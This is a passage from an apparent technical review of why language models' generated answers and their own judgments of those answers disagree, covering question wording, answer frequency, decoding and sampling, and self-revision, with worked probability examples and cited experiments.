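People who have just written a story know it is theirs and remember what they intended, whereas a model judging its own output in a separate query has only the text. Comparing the two therefore favors the people. The closest human equivalent to the model's situation is the trial in which Trouche and colleagues hid who had written the argument.

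None of the model studies discussed so far meets all these conditions. West and colleagues did not test the same people in both roles, and Davidson and colleagues had no human group. Sieker and Zarrieß used human judgments as the answer key but did not test people as speakers and listeners.

Their word-choice task would probably be the easiest to extend to people, because its materials come from an experiment in which Schneider and colleagues (2019) found that people reliably preferred the appropriate word. Each participant could complete some of the sentences and judge the others, then swap the two sets after a delay.

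## Effects of question wording and answer frequency

Generator and validator queries usually have different formats, so a model can seem to contradict itself even if it uses the same information in both roles. The wording of a validator query can bias the verdict toward "yes" or "no". A generator may give a correct answer a low probability only because few people phrase it that way.

### Biased verdicts and shuffled options

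Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured how strongly 29 models favor one verdict. They generated 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir is probably going to be at the party, is it true that he might be there? Some conclusions follow from the premises and others don't, and each question also has a negated version ("is it false that…?"). The bias is

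bias = accuracy when "yes" is right − accuracy when "no" is right

A model that always says "yes" has a bias of 1, and one that always says "no" has a bias of −1.

The direction of the bias varied between models, which answered without a reasoning step where their settings allowed it. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, leaned toward "yes" (+0.84), as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly (+0.10), while Gemma 4 E2B (−0.66) and Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.25) leaned toward "no". A test in which "yes" always counts as the consistent verdict, like the ten yes-or-no tests of Mancoridis and Hitzig, would therefore raise some models' consistency scores and lower others'. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that yes-or-no wording mostly made models give fewer positive answers than a neutral question did, whereas people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them.

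Part of the bias in the stronger models may come from the answer key. Knowing that Savir might be at the party doesn't establish whether he probably will be, but the key counts only "yes" as correct for "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?". Opus 4.7 scored only 25% on negated questions about conclusions that don't follow, compared with 76 to 89% on the other kinds of question. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% when asked whether drawing the conclusion is valid or invalid, which avoids the problem, and 85 to 88% when asked whether the conclusion is true, correct or probable.

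A small change in the negation had a much larger effect. When Hasan and colleagues replaced "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?", Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the second can also be read as a rhetorical question, to which "yes" means "yes, it is correct". If Sonnet always read it that way, it was right in 82.5% of cases. The 61-point drop could therefore come entirely from how Sonnet read the question, without any change in how it judged the inference.

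Multiple-choice questions avoid the words "yes" and "no", but the position of an option can affect whether a model chooses it. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of each question so that every option appeared in every position, and counted how often a model changed its answer. On 1,140 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20% of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23% and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. On easier school science questions, the figures were 6%, 8% and 30%, so position probably matters most when a model is unsure.

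The researchers always used a temperature of zero, so these changes came from position alone. When a model's choice changes with position, it has no single verdict to compare with its answer. Accuracy doesn't reveal this instability. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote a free answer before matching it to an option, the share of unstable MMLU questions fell by almost 8 percentage points, but its accuracy hardly changed.

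Judging each option separately removes the effect of order, but it can produce ties and worsen results on some questions. Hanna and Feng had models score every option from 0 to 100 and took the highest score as the choice. For about a fifth of the MMLU questions, whether Llama and Qwen2.5-7B were right depended on tied scores. All four models also did 12 to 23 points worse than with the usual format on questions with an option such as "all of the above", which can't be judged without seeing the other options.

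Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings. When they scored Gemma-2-9B on science questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model compared Gemma's written answers with the answer key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

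However, the average can stay stable even when answers to individual questions change. People checked a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, and on the hardest science benchmark, Gemma was right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12 for only 52% of the questions. This figure matters more than the average for consistency, which depends on individual questions.

### Asking about a sentence and measuring its probability

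To test a language model's grammar, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", or show it both sentences and ask which is better English. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that the second method also requires the model to interpret the question, apply its grammatical knowledge to the quoted sentences and report the result as "1" or "2".

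The same difference exists for single words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher could also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible of two words (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), judged single sentences and compared pairs. Measuring probabilities gave the best results in nearly all cases. The further a question was from next-word prediction, the less the replies agreed with the probabilities. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when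 they compared two sentences than when they judged one at a time.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a debate about GPT-3 in which the choice of method mattered. Researchers asked three versions of the model whether individual sentences were grammatically correct, and found low accuracy and a bias toward "yes". But when others arranged the same sentences in minimally different pairs and compared their probabilities, language models scored at or near the maximum on most kinds of grammar. Critics replied that this comparison is unfair to people, who have to answer an explicit question.

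Hu and Levy propose treating a model's probabilities as its competence, or underlying knowledge, and its replies to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that a person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but more time does not help a model, so its failures reflect its competence. Hu and Levy note, however, that models can correct some errors if the prompt contains examples or if they write out their reasoning first.

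Probabilities, too, are an imperfect measure of grammatical knowledge, because they also depend on how likely people are to express the message. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the example of "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", which are equally grammatical, although people on Earth rarely have reason to write the second. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ as little as possible, which keeps the message almost the same.

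If answering explicit questions takes extra skill, this demand should lower the scores of less capable models more. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took this idea from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because of its instructions or memory load. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared replies to questions with probabilities for word prediction and grammar, and free answers with a choice among given options for two reasoning tasks. The easier method in each pair gave better results overall. Its advantage shrank as models grew in every task except a set of trick questions, where the trend was not statistically significant.

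Guessing alone could produce the trend on the reasoning tasks and the smaller models' wider gaps on share prices and basketball scores, which weakens this evidence. Hu and Frank measure the gap as the difference between the log-odds of a correct answer under the two methods. If one model can produce 1% of the answers and another 60%, and both guess between two options on the rest, the gap is about 4.6 for the weaker model and 1.0 for the stronger one. The word-prediction results are better evidence because the researchers compared the probabilities of the right word, so guessing played no part. On that task, the gap also shrank during the training of a single model, OLMo 7B.

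Extra demands can't explain every difference between the two methods. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the grammar comparison with 21 open models of up to 405 billion parameters in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, as expected, but larger models did better when they answered questions. If replies were only a noisy report of the probabilities, they should not be more accurate than the probabilities.

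The two methods were accurate but often failed on different sentences. Their agreement was about 0.25 on Cohen's κ, a chance-corrected score like the one Mancoridis and Hitzig used. When both methods are accurate, κ can be low even if they agree on most pairs. For example, if a model picks the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs by either method, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and a κ of 0.25 means agreement on 86.5% of pairs. The two methods would still share only about a third of their errors.

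The researchers also tested whether a model's replies match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage in either grammar or word prediction. So a model's judgment of a sentence contains real information about language, but it does not seem to be based on how likely the model would be to write that sentence.

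### Competition between correct answers

Comparing answers by probability can favor the wrong one, because a model divides probability among different wordings of the same answer. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may rank higher. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

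This is surface form competition: different strings for the same thing have to share a limited amount of probability. To correct for it, Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt such as "the answer is:":

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic prompt)

A rare phrase has a low probability both with and without the question, so its rarity largely cancels out in the ratio of the two probabilities. The ratio then mainly measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

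With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on science questions from OpenBookQA, and from 85.2% to 89.2% on COPA, which tests cause and effect. On the easy questions in ARC, another science test, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. The right answers there often seem to be stock phrases, so an answer's frequency helps identify it as correct, and the correction removes that information.

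Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition by reversing the COPA questions. As a continuation of "The bar closed because", GPT-3 rated "it was 3:30 AM" about 55 times less likely than "it was 3 AM". When the time came first and the model had to predict "the bar closed", both versions scored the same. But across the whole dataset, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy with uncorrected probabilities fell from 85.2% to 83.6% when the questions were reversed. This counts against the researchers' conclusion that competition is the main cause of the errors, although the reversed sentences may also be less natural.

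Competition from unlisted synonyms can change a choice only if enough probability lies outside the list of options, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.50, the second has 0.30, and all unlisted strings together have 0.15. Even if every unlisted string were a synonym of the second option, adding their probability would bring it to only 0.45, so the choice would not change.

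### How verdicts should relate to answer probabilities

The case of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" raises the question of how much the generator and validator can differ without being inconsistent. To answer it, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that is uncertain which answers to a question are valid. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible lists of valid answers. For the noble gases, one list might contain all seven, while another leaves out oganesson.

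The agent's verdict on an answer y, written V(y), is the total probability of the lists that contain y. If lists containing oganesson have a total probability of 0.99, the agent is 99% sure that oganesson is a valid answer.

To produce an answer, the agent draws a list at random, according to these probabilities, and says something on it. It never says an answer that the list leaves out, but it may say some answers on the list far more often than others. Let A(y) be the average probability that it says y when its list contains y. The probability that it says y when asked for a right answer is then

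G(y) = V(y) × A(y)

When asked for a wrong answer, the agent draws a list and says something that is not on it. Let B(y) be the average probability that it says y when its list leaves y out. The probability that it says y is now

W(y) = (1 − V(y)) × B(y)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

G(y) / W(y) = [V(y) / (1 − V(y))] × [A(y) / B(y)]

Rearranging this gives the theorem:

V(y) / (1 − V(y)) = [G(y) / W(y)] × r(y), where r(y) = B(y) / A(y)

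The left-hand side is the odds that the agent considers y valid. These odds equal the probability that the agent gives y when it has to give a right answer, divided by the probability that it gives y when it has to give a wrong one, times a residual r. The theorem requires V(y) to be strictly between 0 and 1, so that neither division is by zero.

Suppose r is 1 and someone asks the agent for a noble gas. It says "helium" with probability 0.40 and "oganesson" with probability 0.0004. If someone asks for something that is not a noble gas, it says "helium" with probability 0.004 and "oganesson" with probability 0.000004.

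| | Asked for a right answer | Asked for a wrong answer | Odds of being valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.004 | 100 to 1 |
| Oganesson | 0.0004 | 0.000004 | 100 to 1 |

The agent is about 99% sure of both answers, although it is a thousand times more likely to say "helium". An agent can therefore be perfectly consistent when it gives the same verdict on two answers that it generates with very different probabilities.

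Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r is close to 1 because a common word is common whether the agent is looking for a right answer or a wrong one. The helium example suggests that this is optimistic. A and B are both about 0.40 for helium, so an agent convinced that helium is not a noble gas would name it 40% of the time when asked for a wrong answer. There are countless other wrong answers, so the true figure would surely be much lower, and so would r.

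A low r does little harm if it is the same for every answer. If r were 0.1 for both gases, a ratio of 100 would correspond to odds of 10 to 1 for both, and the agent would still rank them equally. But if r were 0.1 for helium and 1 for oganesson, the same ratio would correspond to odds of 10 to 1 for helium and 100 to 1 for oganesson. Nobody can check directly whether r is the same for every answer, because r depends on averages over all the agent's possible lists.

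Real models depart from the theory in other ways too. The estimates of V, G and W come from three separate prompts, and a model's replies to them may not reflect one set of beliefs. The estimate of W is probably the least reliable, because developers train models to give right answers and rarely train them to give wrong ones. The theory also assumes that the agent never says anything it believes is invalid, but a model whose judgment does not govern its output would violate this assumption.

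### How much of the gap frequency explains

Before training any model, Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether two versions of the correction bring a generator's scores closer to the validator's log-odds. The first follows the theorem and subtracts the answer's log-probability when the prompt requests a wrong answer. The second subtracts the answer's log-probability without any question, which takes less compute and resembles the earlier correction by Holtzman and colleagues.

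The researchers used three tasks: following detailed writing instructions, completing Python functions, and naming members of a category such as furniture. For each task, they calculated the correlation between generator and validator scores. They also measured the chance that the generator scores a right answer higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% with random scoring.

| | No correction | Wrong-answer correction | No-question correction |
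|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: correlation | 0.163 | 0.253 | 0.440 |
| Instructions: ranking, % | 57.5 | 64.5 | 81.0 |
| Python: correlation | 0.341 | 0.385 | 0.224 |
| Python: ranking, % | 65.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| Categories: correlation | 0.315 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| Categories: ranking, % | 66.9 | 81.2 | 77.7 |

The Python results are for Gemma-4-31B and the others for Gemma-2-9B. The paper's text reports that both corrections improved both measures on every task, but the no-question correction lowered the correlation for Python.

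The correction that follows from the theorem closed between 7% and 24% of the distance from the original correlation to a perfect one. It did better on ranking, where it removed about a fifth of the generator's shortfall relative to the validator for Python and half for categories. The validators ranked answers correctly 90.8% and 94.9% of the time, respectively. Frequency therefore accounts for part of the measured gap, but most of the disagreement in scores remains and could reflect inconsistency in the models or flaws in the approximation.

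On a held-out set of instruction tasks, the gap in ranking accuracy almost disappeared. With the no-question correction, Gemma-2-9B's generator scores ranked 78.2% of pairs correctly and its validator scores 78.4%. The two sets of scores still did not agree closely, with a correlation of only 0.355.

The choice of answers affects how large these improvements look. For Python, the researchers put the variable names in all the correct solutions in capitals so that the programs would be correct but unlikely. This lowers the uncorrected scores of correct answers by design, so the correction may help less on ordinary code.

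For the writing instructions, length probably matters as much as frequency. One prompt required an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, and short emails with too few placeholders had high generation probabilities. The no-question correction raised the correlation on this prompt from −0.24 to 0.64. A long email has a low probability with or without a question, so subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels much of the penalty for length as well as the penalty for unusual words.

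## Effects of sampling and decoding

Even when a model's generator and validator draw on the same information, the model can produce an answer it would reject, because the output also depends on the decoding rule used to turn the generator's probabilities into text. Some contradictions come from this rule and disappear under a different one.

### Random draws and temperature

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, and its validator is always correct. The model's output and the validator's judgment then disagree in 30% of cases at temperature 1, in 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 16% at temperature 0.5, and never under greedy decoding.

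Greedy decoding only helps if the right answer is the most likely one. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong answer 70%, greedy decoding produces the wrong answer every time and the validator rejects it every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would still be right in 30% of cases. A contradiction that persists under greedy decoding therefore isn't due to random sampling.

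In *Inside-Out*, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, they got 21.2% right with greedy decoding and 13.3% with a single random draw at temperature 1. Switching from greedy decoding to a random draw halved the number of questions Gemma-2-9B got right.

Temperatures above 1 can do far more damage, because a model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 wrong ones share the remaining 0.1 equally. At a temperature of 1.5, each wrong token becomes about eight times as likely, and the right token's probability falls to 0.17. Many programs therefore exclude the least likely tokens before each draw, a practice called truncation.

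The damage also depends on how sure the model is before sampling. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) hid 16 facts in novels of up to a million tokens and asked models to retrieve them. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.02 in the shortest texts to 0.37 in the longest. If only two tokens were possible, the likelier one's probability would fall from about 99.7% to 88%. The choice of sampling rule hardly mattered at temperature 1, but at 1.5, plain sampling retrieved 48% of the facts from the longest texts, while the strictest truncation rules retrieved 73 to 78%.

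At high temperatures, a model may fail to give any answer for a validator to judge. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compares 13 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because they ran on until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they stated wrong answers more often. Counting missing answers as wrong would make this look like a gap between generating and judging.

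### Errors in long answers

The longer an answer is, the more likely sampling is to pick a bad token somewhere in it. If each token independently has a 99% chance of keeping the answer correct, a 200-token answer is correct throughout with a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%. A perfect validator would reject the other 87%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) discusses a well-known version of this argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail on long texts.

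Arbuzov and colleagues object that only a few tokens decide whether a text is right. If k of its n tokens are such key tokens, they estimate that

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest. Uncertainty is indeed very uneven. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it on more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means that the next token was practically certain. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60–40 choice. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning can take different directions.

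Uneven error rates alone don't make long answers more likely to be error-free. At 1% per token, a 200-token answer contains two errors on average and has a 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of containing none. If those errors all come from 20 key tokens with an error rate of 10% each, the chance is slightly lower, at 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. The formula gives long answers a better chance only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but have not measured.

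Dependence between errors matters more. Suppose faulty answers contain ten errors each, because one mistake leads to others. If the average is two errors per answer, 80% of answers have no errors. Models can also correct a mistake later in the same text, so an error doesn't always make the final answer wrong.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found direct evidence that errors lead to more errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, its chance of a flawless run would fall below half after 69 turns (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69). Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below half within 15 turns.

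To find out why accuracy declined over successive turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history of that length, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. The decline therefore can't be due to the length of the text alone. Changing the temperature did not affect the overall trends, so random sampling doesn't explain the decline either.

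### Commitment to a wrong first word

A single early mistake in an answer can lead a model to make further false claims that it rejects when asked about them separately. When GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9677 is not a prime number, it justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, call such false justifications snowballed hallucinations.

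"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the replies began with "Yes" or "No". A model computes each token in a limited number of steps, which in theory isn't enough to answer the prime number and flight questions when the problems are large. The first word was often wrong, and the explanation that followed supported it. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

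Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claims from the explanations and asked the same model about them in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. They had used greedy decoding, and temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 made little difference, so random sampling does not explain these contradictions.

The recognition rates may be somewhat too high, because the claims were all false and a validator that always answered "No" would have scored 100%. The two queries also differ in difficulty. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 is much easier than finding out whether 9677 is prime, so a model that rejects the factor might still be unable to correct its original answer. Still, the experiment shows that the models made false statements they could have avoided.

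Reasoning before answering removed most of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models answered all the senator questions correctly and got wrong at most 10% of the prime number questions and at most 30% of the flight connection questions. But a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to others. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors, its text contained false claims that it could identify as false when asked about them separately.

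Models trained to reason seem less influenced by their earlier answers. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate on turn 100 when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training optimized the models for correct results rather than likely continuations, or because the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they had little opportunity to build on the mistakes.

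### Searching for the likeliest answer

As Karan and Du (2025) explain in *Reasoning with Sampling*, greedy decoding chooses one token at a time instead of comparing complete answers, so an early choice can rule out the most likely answer. For example, suppose an answer can start with A or B. A leads to one complete answer with a probability of 0.44, and B leads to two with 0.28 each. Greedy decoding starts with B, because its total is 0.56, and ends up with an answer that is less likely than the one starting with A.

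Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of starting with B rises to 62%. If a program instead squares the probabilities of the three complete answers and rescales them to sum to 1, the answer that starts with A has a 55% chance.

The most likely complete answer can be terrible, however. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) studied a system that translated 2,169 sentences from English to German. Such systems usually use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne instead wrote a program guaranteed to find the most likely translation. It could discard a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below that of a finished one, because adding tokens can only lower the probability.

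| Decoding | Quality (BLEU) | Likeliest translation missed, % | Empty translations, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6 | 0.0 |
| Beam search with ten candidates | 30.3 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.0 | 51.8 |

For more than half of the sentences, the translation model's most likely output was empty. The usual decoding methods gave reasonable translations only because they failed to find the most likely output.

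Exact search can return an empty translation even when sampling rarely does. Suppose a system gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among 10,000 reasonable translations. Each of these has a probability of just under 0.0001, so exact search, which finds the most probable output, always returns the empty translation, while sampling returns it about once in a thousand attempts. Correct answers to ordinary questions also have lower individual probabilities when the total is divided among different wordings.

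On a subset of the sentences, correcting for length by dividing the log-probability by the length raised the score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search reached without the correction. Any competent judge would reject an empty translation, so a better search would widen the gap between what this system produces and what a validator accepts.

Modern language models can still benefit from a moderate preference for likely answers. Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites an answer from a randomly chosen point onward and tends to keep the new version if it is more likely as a whole. It doesn't search for the single most likely answer or use any verdicts on the answers. On mathematics problems, it nearly matched reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. It did better than reinforcement learning on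 programming tasks outside the area of that training. So these models could produce many right answers that ordinary sampling usually missed.

### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

Repeated sampling can distinguish bad luck from a more stubborn gap. If each draw is right with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer in N draws is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each draw has a probability p = 0.01 of being right, 1,000 draws will almost certainly include a right answer. If none of them is right, p is probably below 0.003, because at p = 0.003 there would still be a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer.

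*Inside-Out* sampled 1,000 answers to each question from a model at temperature 1 and used a second model to compare them with the answer key. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The study then added the correct answer to the list and tested whether the first model could tell it apart from the wrong ones. It scored every candidate by its generation probability, by P(True) and with a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the numbers the model computes internally while processing the text.

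The measure of knowledge was the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the correct answer scored higher. The probe beat the better of the other two methods by 40% on average, by 57% for Gemma and by 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it. Under a stricter definition, the figure was 7.2%.

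Selecting one answer from the samples gives a sense of how much each limitation matters:

| How the answer is chosen | Right, % |
|---|---|
| One random draw | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0 |
| Sample with the highest generation probability | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, after adding the correct answer | 32.0 |
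| A right answer whenever the samples contain one | 44.3 |

The last row, coverage, shows that the samples contained a right answer about twice as often as greedy decoding produced one, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The increase from 23.7% to 32.0% comes from answers the probe would have chosen if the model had ever produced them.

The scores can differ, as they did when Gemma was asked who produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all the wrong ones.

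A probe may not measure what a model knows. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had a very small model judge 1,200 logical conclusions, and it answered "YES" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of pairs, but the model's log-odds for "YES" also did so in 89%. Changing the threshold for a "YES" verdict raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the seemingly hidden knowledge was therefore already in the output probabilities, but the model's strong preference for "YES" concealed it.

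Villuri and colleagues found that ten visible features of the text predicted the correctness of answers that models generated themselves at least as well as probes did. The probe in *Inside-Out* could have a similar weakness. It learned from right answers produced by greedy decoding and wrong ones sampled at a high temperature, so it may have learned in part to tell ordinary answers from odd ones.

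The 9% figure depends on the probe, but the broader gap between judgment and generation appears without it. P(True) ranked answers better than generation probabilities did for all three models and all four kinds of question. A right answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 draws also has a very low generation probability, whatever the probe measures.

### Repeated sampling in reasoning models

Researchers use the same test to find out what reinforcement learning adds to a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares the coverage of models before and after this training. On mathematics and similar tasks, the trained models did better with one attempt, but their advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. In these cases, training mainly raised the probability of right answers that the original model could already produce.

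High coverage can also come from guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. An untrained model reached 100% coverage on these problems after 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among 30 answers would reach 97% after 100 attempts.

Allowing more attempts doesn't always close the gap between the original model and the trained one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, on one class of agent tasks, the original model scored slightly higher than the trained model with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model led by 4 points with 64 attempts.

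Sampling also fails to recover many facts that a model can recall by reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, drawing up to 100 answers per question. Coverage remained higher with reasoning as the number of draws grew, and in some cases was nearly twice as high. The two settings should have converged if reasoning only made accessible answers more likely. Most of the questions needed no chain of logical steps.

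Part of the benefit of reasoning came from having more tokens to compute with. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on one dataset was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when Gekhman and colleagues replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. A single "Let me think." helped less. Related facts helped too. Without reasoning, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal, but it could when given a list of the first nine, taken from its own reasoning.

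This kind of recall can also go wrong in the way Zhang and colleagues described. On a second dataset, 71.1% of the answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, but 32.2% were right when at least one was false. Much of this gap arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answers. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

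Calderon and colleagues also found that unlucky draws don't explain most failures of recall. They drew eight answers per question at temperature 1 and counted a question as answered only if more than half of the gradable answers were right. In models trained to reason, reasoning helped by increasing the share of right answers to the same question, rather than by making the answers more varied so that one was more likely to be right. It helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points for facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for facts from the most-read.

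Sampling can explain a contradiction between a model's output and its judgment when the right answer is the most likely one or appears regularly in further samples. It can't explain why a model fails to produce a fact in 100 attempts and then recalls it after reasoning. The fact is stored, but the question alone gives the right answer too low a probability. Reasoning adds text before the answer, which changes the probabilities used to sample it.

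## Revising an answer without outside feedback

A model can also revise its answer by writing more text after it. A program gives the model its first answer, often prompts it for a critique, and then prompts it for a new answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside feedback, such as a tool's output or a reference answer. A model that recognises errors better than it avoids them should benefit from this, but many models don't.

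### Repairs and damage

Revision can turn wrong answers into right ones, but it can also do the reverse. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, u the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it damages. Then

accuracy after revision = a + (1 − a)u − ad

so revision helps only if

(1 − a)u > ad

If 90% of a model's first answers are right and revision damages 5% of those, it loses 4.5 right answers in every hundred. Only ten answers were wrong to begin with, so revision has to repair more than 45% of them to improve accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this requirement rises steeply with initial accuracy. The repair rate has to exceed three times the damage rate if 75% of the first answers are right, and 19 times if 95% are. At 95%, a model that damages more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy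 even if it repairs every error.

*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports results for one round of Self-Refine, where a model criticises its answer and then rewrites it. The task was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each corrected a third of their wrong answers. GPT-4o also changed 65% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose from 17% to 34% because it had few right answers to lose. DeepSeek-R1 changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, 45%, but its accuracy fell from 85% to 52% because most of its answers had been right.

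A small net change can also result from many changes in both directions. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator matter. In that test, a review step led GPT-5.6 Terra to correct 17 choices and add 15 errors. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 and added 10.

Both rates depend on how well the model judges and on how well it produces. If a model revises only the answers it rejects, then

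u = P(rejects | wrong) × P(new answer right | wrong answer rejected)

d = P(rejects | right) × P(new answer wrong | right answer rejected)

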